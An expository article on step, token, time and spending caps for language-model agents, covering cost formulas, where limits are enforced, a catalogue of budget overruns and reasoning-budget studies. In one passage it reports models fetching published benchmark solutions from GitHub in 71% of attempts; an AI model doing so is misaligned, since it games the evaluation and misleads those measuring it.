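# Step, token and time limits on language-model agents: enforced caps and prompted budgets

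## What can be limited in an agent's run, and where the limit sits

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. On each pass, the model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then either answers or requests a tool, such as a command line, a web search or a file editor. A program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model. Every pass takes time and uses tokens, which are units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. Providers charge by the token. Operators therefore limit runs, either by writing the limit into the agent's instructions and relying on the model to follow it, or by having software outside the model track what the run uses and end it at the limit. Many do both, and most of the published evidence on how well either method works dates from 2025 and 2026.

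Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example of the loop in the manual for its Agent SDK, a package for building agents. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. In the first step, Claude calls the test command, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. In the second, Claude reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth response is plain text with no tool call, so the loop ends. A step is one model response and the tool calls it makes, so this run took four steps, with five tool calls in total. A cap of two steps would have ended the run before the edit. Without a cap, the loop continues until Claude stops calling tools, which Anthropic considers fine for well-defined tasks but risky for requests like "improve this codebase".

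### Four quantities and a price

Steps are the easiest to count. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compared eight frameworks for building agents and found a step limit and a timeout in every one. But the unit varies. *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation program Inspect, defines a "turn" as one model generation. A separate limit counts messages, and one turn often produces several. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of agents on computational biology, used Inspect and capped its runs at 24 hours or 5,000 messages, which allows a good deal fewer than 5,000 steps. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a whole run as one logical turn of a chat, however many model calls it contains, but the max_turns setting on the same page counts passes through the agent's loop.

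A step cap may also not cover the whole run. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three coding harnesses under a common step cap. The cap counted only the main conversation and left out model calls by subagents, which are agents that the main agent can start to do part of its work.

A model reads input tokens and writes output tokens, which include the reasoning tokens it generates before its visible answer. One kind of limit caps the output tokens in a single response, and another caps the total over a run. They are easy to confuse because both can be called max_tokens, as they are in Docker's *Budget*, the manual page on spending limits for its agent program.

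A tool call can be anything from reading a file to training a model, and one step may contain several calls. Operators sometimes cap the use of a particular tool. Ye and Tan, for example, allowed one research agent six web searches. Wall-clock time is the total time from start to finish. Inspect also measures working time, which excludes waits for a busy server or a person's approval.

Money is a fifth quantity, which software calculates by multiplying the number of tokens of each type by their price. A money cap is therefore only as accurate as the price list. Inspect raises an error if an evaluator sets a cost limit without providing prices for every model. Docker's program warns the user if a model has no price and adds nothing to the total for that model.

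### Why a cap on one leaves the others open

A command that hangs uses time but no tokens. A single tool call can also use many tokens in little time if it starts a script that sends thousands of requests to a model. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on GPT 5.6 Sol that reasoned it should monitor its budget, then launched a script to label thousands of samples through model calls and soon used up the budget.

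The gap between steps and tokens opens even when nothing goes wrong, because a basic harness sends the entire conversation again at every step. Suppose the first request holds s tokens (instructions, tool descriptions and the task) and each step adds d tokens of model output and tool results. The first step sends s tokens, the second s + d, and step number k sends s + (k − 1)d. Over n steps the total input is

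ns + dn(n − 1)/2

With s = 5,000 and d = 2,000, an agent sends 2.7 million input tokens over 50 steps and 10.4 million, nearly four times as many, over 100 steps.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, derive the same formula and use it to calculate an elasticity, the percentage by which input grows when the number of steps grows by 1%. The elasticity is always above 1 and approaches 2 as runs get longer. In the example above, it is 1.93 at 50 steps. They did the calculation because agents on three benchmarks read about 16% more input tokens, but succeeded about as often as before, after automatic optimisers rewrote their instructions. The optimisers often added rules to re-check work, which the agents followed by taking extra steps.

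The values of s and d depend heavily on the harness. Liu and Han measured the system prompt and tool definitions that accompany every step at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. A small s does not guarantee a low token total. On hard programming tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104, its history grew with each step, and it used the most tokens of any harness.

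Total input grows quadratically when a harness re-sends the full history at every step. If the harness holds each request to a fixed size, total input grows in proportion to the number of steps. For turns of 500 tokens and a fixed window of 4,000, *Agentic Context Management* (2026) puts the total for full re-sending at roughly 6 times the fixed-window total after 100 turns and 13 times after 200. *Green SARC* (2026) also tested the quadratic formula against 8,902 real chat conversations and found that cumulative input did not grow quadratically. Those were conversations between people and chatbots of at most 45 turns, so they are weak evidence about agents that read files and logs. In Liu and Han's agent runs, input per step did climb as the formula assumes, but it dropped sharply wherever the harness had replaced old history with a summary.

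Evaluators therefore often combine several caps on a run. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) limited each trial to 2 million cumulative tokens, 7,200 seconds and 200 steps per agent, and each response to 30,000 or 32,000 output tokens. One of its three harnesses also had a limit of $75 per task, which no run was stopped for exceeding. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) capped runs at 70 steps and replies at 32,768 output tokens. Together, these two caps limit a run's output to about 2.3 million tokens (70 × 32,768). They do not set a similar limit on its input, which long tool results can increase at every step, up to the size of the model's context window (the most text it can read at once).

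### Cached input and weighted counts

Most of the repeated input is cheap. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its earlier work and charge a lower rate for that part, called cached input. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) found that cached tokens made up 94.1% of all input in six experiments with coding agents. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) gives prices for Anthropic's Sonnet of $3 per million fresh input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. At those rates, and with perfect caching, the input of the 100-step run costs about $3.70 instead of $31, and that of the 50-step run about $1.10 instead of $8. Even with caching, doubling the steps more than triples the input cost. These figures exclude output and any surcharge for writing to the cache.

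A plain token count therefore overstates the cost of a long run. Sonthalia and colleagues used a weighted count in its place. They gave agents a file with millions of records to classify, far too many to put to a large model one by one, and asked for answers to all of them within 10 hours and 5 million tokens. They counted those tokens as

fresh input + cached input/10 + 2 × output

The counting rule greatly affects how many steps a token budget covers. With s and d as in the example, and leaving output aside, a budget of 5 million tokens covers 68 steps if tokens are unweighted and 212 under the weighted rule.

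The weights only approximate prices. In the September 2026 price list that Sonthalia and colleagues print for their ten models, output costs three to six times as much as fresh input, so weighting output at twice fresh input undercounts the spending of agents that write or reason at length. The discount for cached input also varies. Liu and Han found one vendor charging 0.287 of the full price and another 0.033. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* weights cached input, fresh input and output in the ratio 1:2:12, while Docker's token budget counts all types equally. Two budgets of "5 million tokens" can therefore differ severalfold, and comparing them requires knowing how each counts tokens.

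### Where a limit can sit

A limit can take effect at six places, from the text that the model reads down to the machine that the agent runs on.

| Place | What is visible there | What it can stop | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The conversation; consumption only if the harness reports it | Nothing by force | Whoever writes the instructions |
| Request parameter | One model response | That response, at a maximum length | The developer of the harness, call by call |
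| Harness | Steps, tool calls, time, and the tokens of each finished model call | The next step, and in some designs a running tool | Whoever configures the run |
| Gateway (a server between agent and model provider) | Every model call that passes through it | The next model call | The gateway's administrator |
| Provider's account settings | All use on the account | Further calls from the account or a user | The account's administrators |
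| Container or operating system | Processes, memory, network traffic, the clock | Any process inside, even in mid-command | The machine's administrator |

A model can exceed a budget given in its prompt, and a budget that appears only in the first message can also disappear during a long conversation. When a conversation nears the size of the context window, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

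The request parameter, by contrast, is a rigid limit on each response and doesn't account for the run as a whole. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) capped each response at 1,024 tokens. In 9,841 successful episodes, the median response took 152 tokens and 99% took 476 or fewer. But the cap was tight for some models whose reasoning tokens counted against it, and a cut-off response ended the episode. Many models also accept an effort setting, which lowers the usual amount of reasoning without capping it.

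The main difficulty with limits in the harness is that the cost of a call is known only when the call returns. Ye and Tan class budgets over many calls as fully enforceable and money ceilings as approximate. But even for the budgets they class as fully enforceable, their mechanism stops the run only after the total has passed the threshold, when the operator already owes for the call that crossed it. Anthropic and Docker both advise leaving some headroom for this reason. Some designs instead estimate the cost and can refuse a call before sending it. Another weakness is that Docker keeps its counters in memory, so a restart sets them to zero even if the old conversation resumes. Raising a Docker budget requires editing a configuration file, which leaves the decision with a person only as long as the agent cannot write to that file.

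A gateway covers model calls that may bypass the harness, such as those from a script the agent has started, if the script can reach the model only through the gateway. The gateway does not detect a local command that runs for hours without calling a model.

Account settings are the coarsest of the six. Companies that build products on top of language models offer settings similar to those of model providers. Tabnine, which sells a coding assistant, lets an administrator cap monthly token costs for the organisation and for each user, and whichever cap is reached first applies. LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for testing prompts, lets only admins and owners change its daily token limit. An agent without an administrator's credentials cannot raise such a limit, but one runaway agent can use up everyone else's allowance on the account.

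The container, a sealed-off environment in which the agent's programs run, does not track tokens, but it is the place to stop a process that no longer responds to the harness and to block network access. Liu and Han ran each attempt in its own container and blocked all connections except the one to the model. They had discarded earlier runs with web access, in which DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution from the code-hosting site GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

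### Enforced caps, advisory budgets and alerts

An enforced cap holds whatever the model does, because software outside the model applies it. An advisory budget is a number given to the model, which the model may exceed. Ye and Tan call these hard and soft enforcement. Configuration files do not always show whether a limit is enforced or advisory. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) lists limits of 3,600 seconds, a million tokens and 200 tool calls. The harness cancels the loop at the deadline and refuses the next model call once the tokens run out. For the tool-call limit, the only documented behavior is that the harness records the figure.

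The same limit can be both enforced by the harness and stated to the agent. Sonthalia and colleagues told their agents that the harness would stop them at either budget, gave them tools to check what was left, and stopped them when they reached one. Of 60 runs, 21 ended at the token cap, and eight of those had not delivered the required file of answers. The cap limited token use, but the warnings did not ensure that the agents finished in time.

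A spending alert differs from both because it informs a person and leaves the agent running. Manifest, a service that tracks agents' token use and cost, offers alerts and blocks. A "notify" rule sends an email when use reaches a threshold, but the agent can keep running until somebody reads the email and acts. A "block" rule refuses further requests with the standard HTTP error for too many requests. The block lifts at the start of the next hour, day, week or month, so a stuck agent that keeps retrying under a daily limit can use up the full limit again every day.

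### What happens at the limit

OpenAI's package raises an error when a run passes its maximum number of steps. In a post on the company's developer forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user complained that they could not recover the last tool result, although the agent seemed to have done some of the work. OpenAI lets developers supply a function that runs when the agent exceeds the limit and returns a final output in place of the error. In the manual's example, that output is a fixed message that tells the user the agent could not finish and asks for a narrower request. Anthropic's package returns an error result that includes the cost so far and a session number that a developer can use to resume the run. Evaluation programs tend to treat reaching the limit as a normal end to the run and grade whatever the agent has produced by then. The UK AI Security Institute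 says that in Inspect this grade is nearly always "incorrect".

When a response is truncated, or cut off at its maximum length, the attempt may be unaffected or may fail, depending on what the harness does next. When Liu and Han ran the model Qwen3.8-27B on 447 programming tasks, Claude Code hit its response cap in 52 of them and prompted the model to continue. OpenCode does not continue truncated responses, and 34 of its attempts ended with one. All but one of those attempts failed, and OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses. A larger cap raised its passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

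A gentler design allows the model one last call to summarise what it has done and what remains. Inspect lets developers suspend the token count for a block of code, and its manual gives a call that writes a summary as the example. Tokens used there are still billed but don't count towards the cap, so an operator who wants the cap to be exact has to lower it by the number of tokens the summary uses.

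The harness can also pause and ask a person whether to continue. Docker does this for its step limit but not for budgets, where a stop is final until somebody edits the configuration. Pausing keeps the work and uses no tokens, but it suits a supervised session better than an overnight job, which may sit idle until morning.

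## Sixty-three recorded budget overruns

When an agent overspends, its user often complains on a GitHub issue tracker, an open-source project's public list of bug reports and requests. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 110 such entries from 2023 to April 2026 and counted 63 as confirmed incidents. These incidents show which faults make agents overspend and how often a cap would have helped.

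### How the cases were found and sorted

Khan, an independent researcher, began with GitHub projects tagged as agent software that had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Khan kept a project if it offered a budget, cost or token option, or if someone had filed an issue whose title mentioned a cost overrun. This left 21 projects. They include frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and Mastra, and ready-made coding agents, such as Aider and Claude Code.

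Khan then searched the projects' issue trackers for words like "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and listed 167 candidates. Khan kept an entry if it reported a loss in money or tokens, described a specific mechanism, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. The 57 rejected entries included duplicates, bugs unrelated to cost, and questions from users who had misunderstood a feature.

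In the first round, queries returned about 950 results, which a language model narrowed down before a person read them, so the 167 are not everything the search found. Khan says the two rounds that supplied nearly all the cases took place in summer and autumn 2025, but 15 cases are from 2026.

The 110 entries consist of 63 confirmed incidents, 28 gaps that a maintainer acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases. An incident counts as confirmed if a user reported a cost overrun with reproducible symptoms, even without a bill or a stated amount.

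A second rater, Zahid Hussain of the company Mindgigs, labelled the entries again without seeing the first set of labels. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce, here about 35%:

κ = (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.837

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.837 is high. It measures how consistently two raters applied four labels: a bug that the project fixed, a bug that it left unfixed, a problem that maintainers described as inherent or intended, and a feature request. The raters did not score the split that gives the count of 63. Khan alone divided the reports into groups of 63, 28, 14 and 5, and that split cannot be reproduced from the published labels.

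### Eight mechanisms

Khan also grouped all 110 entries, including the feature requests, by what drove up the cost. The raters agreed much less on these groups, choosing the same one for only 58 entries (a kappa of 0.44), and Khan calls the grouping exploratory.

| Mechanism | Entries | Projects | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Wrong or missing cost figures | 22 | 9 | 0.78 |
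| Ballooning context | 13 | 7 | 0.37 |
| Storage costs | 13 | 5 | 0.53 |
| Missing budget controls | 12 | 6 | 0.18 |
| Delegation to subagents | 11 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 | 0.65 |

In a retry loop, the software repeats an action that has just failed or that it has already completed. One Aider user lost $13.55 to such a loop, and the maintainer fixed the bug the same day. Another reported $83 in charges in one day after Aider kept resending requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding its rate limit. The maintainer attributed that case to how Aider displayed its figures, so the true loss is uncertain. In Claude Code, a bug made the program summarise old messages repeatedly, and one user spent $235 in four days. Anthropic patched the bug two days after the report.

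Wrong usage figures can hide a budget overrun or make one appear where there was none. A LangChain function reported 815 input tokens for a request that a second count put at about 13,000, roughly 16 times as many.

The largest single model call in the catalogue resulted from context growth in Mastra. Mastra can run a second model that observes the agent's work, and in runs with many tool calls, one request to that observer reached 2 million tokens. One user had set Mastra's token limiter to 127,000 tokens. The limiter ran when the agent loaded its memory but not before each model call in the loop, so the context could still grow past the limit during a run. A maintainer closed the report, saying this was by design.

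Token counts don't include storage costs. One Mastra user, whose agent saved its conversations to a hosted database, ran up more than $100 in charges over 20 or 30 test conversations. The project added a warning to its documentation but did not change the code.

The largest documented loss is in the group for missing budget controls. A user of Danswer, an open-source program that answers questions from a company's documents, warned others in 2024 after spending €2,000 (about $2,150) in a few days. This report accounts for most of the money recorded in the catalogue, since most entries give no amount. Users had been asking for budget controls since at least April 2023, when one asked the developers of AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, for soft and hard caps on each session.

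Subagents that share a budget can exceed it when they run at the same time. Suppose an agent starts three subagents, and each one checks the shared balance before its model call and records its usage afterwards. If all three check at the same moment, they see the same balance and all go ahead. In a reconstruction by Khan, three calls of 23 units each exceeded a cap of 60 in this way, using 69 in total. A lock that lets only one subagent at a time check the balance and reserve units for its call prevents this.

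Khan describes this race as the pattern behind all 11 entries in the group, but some fit poorly. In one, a session of the agent OpenClaw made 123 calls to Anthropic's Opus model in 16 minutes and spent $4.85. OpenClaw had no cap, so it had no shared balance to misread. In another, OpenAI's Codex failed to free the slots of finished subagents and eventually could not start new ones, which is closer to the opposite of overspending. The race is a real programming error, but the catalogue is weaker evidence of how often it has cost anyone money.

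A silently dropped setting is an option that a developer chooses but the framework never applies. One user wanted the software to stop retrying after a timeout, but it ignored the max_retries option. This case could equally be classed as a retry loop, and such overlaps explain much of the disagreement between the raters.

The media group includes a LangChain user whose program put an image into the prompt as a long string of text. The image came to 254,201 tokens, about 31 times the model's input limit. The provider probably rejected the request, so the user may have lost a run but no money.

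### Recurrence without a rate

The catalogue shows that budget overruns recur in projects with different developers and code, including the model companies' own products. Claude Code has two entries, and a maintainer of OpenAI's agent package admitted that the package had nothing "amazing" for runs that exceed their maximum number of steps. A multi-agent example in the manual for Pydantic AI, another framework, failed because it hit the token limit set in the example.

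The catalogue doesn't measure how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because their users had reported overruns, searched for words that such reports contain, and had no count of runs without overruns. The sample leaves out closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent, issues in languages other than English, and anything that companies didn't disclose. LangChain and its sister projects account for 33 entries, but they also have many users. Entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, but agent use also grew.

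Khan also reports no case in which somebody prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it. The method was very unlikely to find one, because nobody has a reason to file a bug report when a cap works as intended.

To reduce the selection problem, Khan assembled a second cohort of 20 projects, chosen by star ranking under the search term "LLM agent", whether or not anybody had complained about costs. Khan read 186 of the 3,461 issues in full and found 63 that seemed to qualify, in 12 of the 20 projects. The match with the 63 confirmed incidents appears to be a coincidence. The four main mechanisms appeared again, along with a new one involving rate limits.

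This is better evidence that the problem is widespread, but it has its own weaknesses. Only one person coded the cohort. The evidence covers the whole discussion for about 25 of the 63 issues, and only the title and first comment for the rest. The original keywords would have caught 61 of the 63, but that doesn't show how many relevant issues were missed among the thousands that nobody read closely. Twelve of the 20 projects had at least one qualifying issue, but a popular project with hundreds of issues can have one even if overruns are uncommon among its users.

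### A $500 bill and a $47,000 story

Public bug reports are brief, and few follow a case from the first prompt to the bill. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a fuller first-hand account. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, had used OpenAI's Codex app for months at low cost. After a glitch erased the app's chats, Albergotti asked Codex to revive an ambitious project and then left for two weeks in Europe. The agent ran on a home computer that Albergotti could reach only remotely and did not check because the connection was poor. The agent kept reviewing the same data.

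The account was set to buy another $5 of credit whenever the balance ran out, and on some days it did so more than 20 times. By early July 2026 the total was just under $500. OpenAI gave no refund. Codex, which had written the agent's prompt, explained that the agent had taken it "too literally". That explanation is a guess, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have confirmed it. The bill kept growing because Albergotti had never set a limit on the automatic purchases. Without them, the agent would have stopped when its $5 balance ran out.

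A much larger figure circulates online: $47,000 spent by agents that talked to each other for 11 days. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises an account from GetOnStack, a company that was building a platform for running agents. GetOnStack had four LangChain agents researching market data. One asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and neither could end the exchange. The reported costs for the four weeks were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, a total of $25,658, which leaves $21,342 of the $47,000 unexplained. ZenML warns that the account is also a product pitch.

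The details change from one retelling to the next. Pan (2026), in *Tool Call Convergence*, describes a verifier agent that kept rejecting another agent's work without giving a reason, and says this lasted 264 hours (11 days). Anhaia writes in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* that the dashboard looked normal throughout and the team learned of the loop from the invoice. In Rapid Flow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, the team found the bill when it finally looked at the dashboard.

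Anhaia traces the story to a Medium post that the site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. Rapid Flow Automation identifies the post's author as Teja Kusireddy, an engineer. The closest text to the original is Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, which tells the story in the first person and repeats the figures for the first and last weeks. The $47,000 figure therefore comes from secondary reports of one company's account. Such a loop is entirely plausible, but the figure is too poorly supported to show what such loops cost.

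### What a cap would have stopped

A step cap is the obvious remedy for loops. Albergotti's agent would probably have hit any reasonable cap within a day, and so would the agents in the $47,000 story, as long as the counter covered their whole exchange. A counter that resets with each run may never reach its limit if every message between two agents starts a new run.

Ending a loop does not complete the task, however. In one catalogue entry, an agent built with LangGraph, a framework from the makers of LangChain, kept retrying a database query until the step limit stopped it, and the user reported a bug.

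Step caps are also a poor substitute for spending limits. A user of the agent nanobot complained about this in March 2026 after losing $2.70, and proposed a maximum cost per message. In one of Khan's tests, an agent limited to five iterations spent about 14 times its intended budget of half a cent. If the software resends a failed request within a single step, as it may after a rate-limit error, the retry does not count toward the cap.

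A token cap would have stopped Claude Code's summarising loop if it counted the tokens used to write the summaries. Docker's budgets do count them, and once a budget is exhausted, the program stops using a model to write summaries. But a cap that counts tokens only after each call could not have prevented Mastra's 2-million-token request, because the whole excess came in one call. Preventing it would have required a limit on request size, checked before the request was sent.

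A spending cap would have reduced the two largest well-documented losses, Danswer's and Albergotti's. But most of the amounts in the catalogue are below $100, and a company-wide cap of several thousand dollars would not have stopped any of those. Microsoft, which promotes cost control for individual runs, argues that a monthly cap on a team or an access key cannot stop a runaway agent, because the total is known only after the run has finished. That objection is fair for OpenClaw's 16-minute overrun, but a provider that updates its totals daily could stop an 11-day loop on the second day.

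Docker points out that if every agent has its own allowance, a run can spend N times the maximum by starting N subagents. Its program therefore makes all the subagents in a run share one budget.

Khan argues that a working spending cap would limit the loss in all eight groups, but would remove the cause only in the 12 entries where the missing control was itself the fault. The first claim is too strong for two of the groups. A cap that relies on a counter showing 815 tokens instead of 13,000 will take effect far too late, and a cap on model spending doesn't limit what a database company charges for storage. The first problem requires a correct counter, and the second requires an agent that stores less data.

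Dropped settings also need to be fixed. They are a particular problem for anyone who relies on caps, because a cap is usually a setting itself, and a framework that ignores max_retries may also ignore a token limit. The operator can test this beforehand by setting the limit very low and checking that the run stops.

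## Asking a reasoning model to be brief, and cutting it off

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and this thinking often makes up most of the response. To shorten it, an operator can state a token limit in the prompt or have the software that runs the model end the reasoning at a set point. Ending it this way may cut the model off before it has reached an answer.

### Token limits in the prompt

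Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested stated limits on two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each prompt gave a grade-school mathematics problem and asked the model to keep its reasoning under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens. Verma repeated the test with five random seeds and counted the reasoning tokens.

| Model | Tokens requested | Mean tokens used | Difference | Accuracy |
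|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

Both models overshot the tightest limit and stayed well below the loosest. With a limit of 256, Qwen3-8B went over on 82.5% of the problems. The differences in accuracy were small and within the variation between seeds.

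Asking a model to stay within a token limit can lower its average token use, but it can't guarantee a maximum. Qwen3-8B used 41% fewer tokens with a limit of 256 than with a limit of 1,024, and the larger model used 30% fewer, with no clear loss of accuracy. Verma concludes that each model reasons for about as long as the problem needs, and that a stated limit controls neither token use nor accuracy. Given these reductions, the claim about token use is too strong.

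In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), Han and colleagues described "token elasticity": a model may write more when asked to meet a very small budget than when given a moderate one. Verma's figures don't show this effect, since both models' reasoning got shorter with each tighter request. But 256 tokens is still about 60% of what the models used at that setting, so the test is weak evidence about budgets of a few dozen tokens.

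Models can exceed a requested limit by much more on harder problems than on grade-school ones, which need little reasoning. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) told several commercial models to think for at most 2,048 tokens. xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast averaged 1,866 tokens on MATH-500, which contains competition problems of mixed difficulty, but 9,361 on AIME, a much harder contest for American high-school students. Results from the models that stayed under 2,048 tokens are less informative. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, averaged 2,039 tokens on AIME, so close to the limit that software was probably cutting off its responses.

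### Reasoning that leaves no room for an answer

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of coding tasks. They allowed 32,000 tokens per response for reasoning and code together, with no separate limit on reasoning. If a model reaches 32,000 tokens while still reasoning, its response contains no code. They call this reasoning-trace overflow.

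Overflow was generally rare on tasks that asked for a short function, although Nvidia's OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7% of them. It was common on competitive-programming problems, and more than half of the responses overflowed for several combinations of model and task set. Some models also overflowed often on questions about short functions, where the answer is only a few tokens long, so long programs were not the only cause.

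Twist and colleagues detected a loop, which they defined as a passage repeated at least three times over at least 2,000 characters, in 94% of the overflowed responses. But 99% of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and then answered contained no loop. Larger Qwen models overflowed far less than smaller ones. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, which on some prompts never stopped reasoning and scored near zero on benchmarks unless software intervened.

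Twist and colleagues then tried to shorten the reasoning with instructions. They asked the models to be concise, to use no more than 8,000 reasoning tokens, to consider only key aspects such as inputs and edge cases, or to plan before solving the task.

They also tested forced transitions, a technique that ends the reasoning without ending the response. It is also called budget forcing, the name that Muennighoff and colleagues gave it in *s1* (2025). It makes use of the marker that a reasoning model writes when it has finished thinking and is about to answer:

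1. The operator sets a reasoning budget that is smaller than the limit on the whole response.
2. The model reasons as usual while the software counts its tokens. If the model finishes within the budget, the software does nothing.
3. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the budget, the software inserts the end-of-reasoning marker into the text, as if the model had written it.
4. The model continues from that point. In its training, an answer always followed this marker, so it now writes an answer based on the reasoning it has done so far.
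5. The answer can use whatever is left of the limit on the whole response.

A reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens within an overall limit of 32,000, for example, leaves at least 24,000 tokens for the code. Enforcing the budget requires control over how the text is generated, so the technique is available mainly for open-weight models. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, offers it as a setting.

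Twist and colleagues tried reasoning budgets from zero to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000. The table gives averages over the six task sets, and its last column shows each model at its best budget.

| Model | With added instructions | With forced transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Overflow fell from 21.4% to 3.6% with the "key aspects" instruction, at similar accuracy | More accurate than with ordinary reasoning |
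| Qwen3-32B | Lost 17 to 19 points of accuracy with the "concise" and "key aspects" instructions, but little with the 8,000-token limit | As accurate as with ordinary reasoning, or slightly more |
| OLMo3-7B | The share of responses that reasoned past 8,000 tokens fell from 36% to 22% with the stated limit | More accurate |
| Llama-R1-8B | Still overflowed on more than 34% of tasks with the best instruction | More accurate, and mean output fell from about 15,000 to 7,900 tokens |
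| CodeReason-7B | Still overflowed on more than 45% of tasks with the best instruction | Almost 20 points more accurate, and mean output fell from about 20,000 to 13,000 tokens |
| OpenReason-7B | Overflowed more with every instruction | Most accurate with no reasoning at all |

The stated limit of 8,000 tokens is the closest parallel to Verma's test, and it worked no better here. It made only OLMo3-7B reason past 8,000 tokens much less often. An instruction to be brief can also lengthen the output, as it did for OpenReason-7B. But this was not token elasticity in Han's sense, because the model overflowed more with every instruction, including the one that set no limit on length.

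Forced transitions did better because they produced answers in responses that would otherwise have contained none. A model stuck in a loop gains nothing from another 20,000 tokens. The results in the table are somewhat better than an operator should expect, though, because Twist and colleagues picked the best budget for each model after seeing the scores. An operator has to choose one in advance, and the right choice depends on the task. On competitive programming, the two larger Qwen models often kept improving as the budget grew. On the short-answer questions, they got most of the benefit from the first few thousand tokens.

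### Ceilings that a gateway changes

Some providers accept a limit on reasoning tokens as a request parameter. Unlike the limit on total response length, this limit is not always enforced, and an operator who uses several providers through one gateway may not notice when it isn't.

Kraishan (2026) ran into this problem in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* while testing whether longer reasoning makes models less prone to cognitive biases. The experiment used 12,350 calls through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. For the reasoning models, Kraishan requested ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded how many reasoning tokens each response reported.

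| Model | Mean tokens, ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Kraishan reports that, according to OpenRouter's documentation, Anthropic's models apply the token ceiling directly, and that no Claude call exceeded it. OpenAI's reasoning models accept only an effort level, so OpenRouter converts the token ceiling into one. GPT-5.1 did practically the same amount of reasoning under all three ceilings.

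The documentation does not cover how the companies that host open-weight models treat the ceiling. They did not enforce it in Kraishan's data, where 79% of DeepSeek R1 calls and 52% of Qwen3 calls went over 1,024 tokens. Both models also averaged more than 1,000 reasoning tokens when the requested ceiling was zero. Kraishan advises researchers to report the tokens that models actually used. An operator could use the same counts to see that a ceiling isn't working, though only after the provider has charged for the calls.

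Setting a model's effort level does not replace an enforced token limit. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a test built around a guessing game, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single call. It reached its output limit of 64,000 tokens before finishing its visible answer. Raising the limit did not help, because the reasoning grew until it used the extra tokens. At medium effort, the model outperformed two competitors running at high effort.

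### What a hard limit costs

A cap on the whole response is the crudest limit because it reserves no tokens for the answer. Verma capped Qwen3-8B at 256 tokens with reasoning switched on. The model spent all 256 on reasoning in every response. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program sometimes found the right answer in the unfinished reasoning. When Verma asked for 256 tokens without enforcing the limit, the same model exceeded it and scored 92%. The comparison is rough because Verma does not name the problems used in the capped run, but a difference in problems probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

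Zeng and colleagues measured how much cutting off responses hurt the performance of six larger models on 1,288 mathematics problems from four benchmarks, including AIME and MATH-500. They lowered the response limit from 32K to 1K tokens (1K is 1,024). The table lists the models by average response length at the 32K limit.

| Model | Mean tokens at 32K | Accuracy at 32K | 16K | 8K | 4K | 1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
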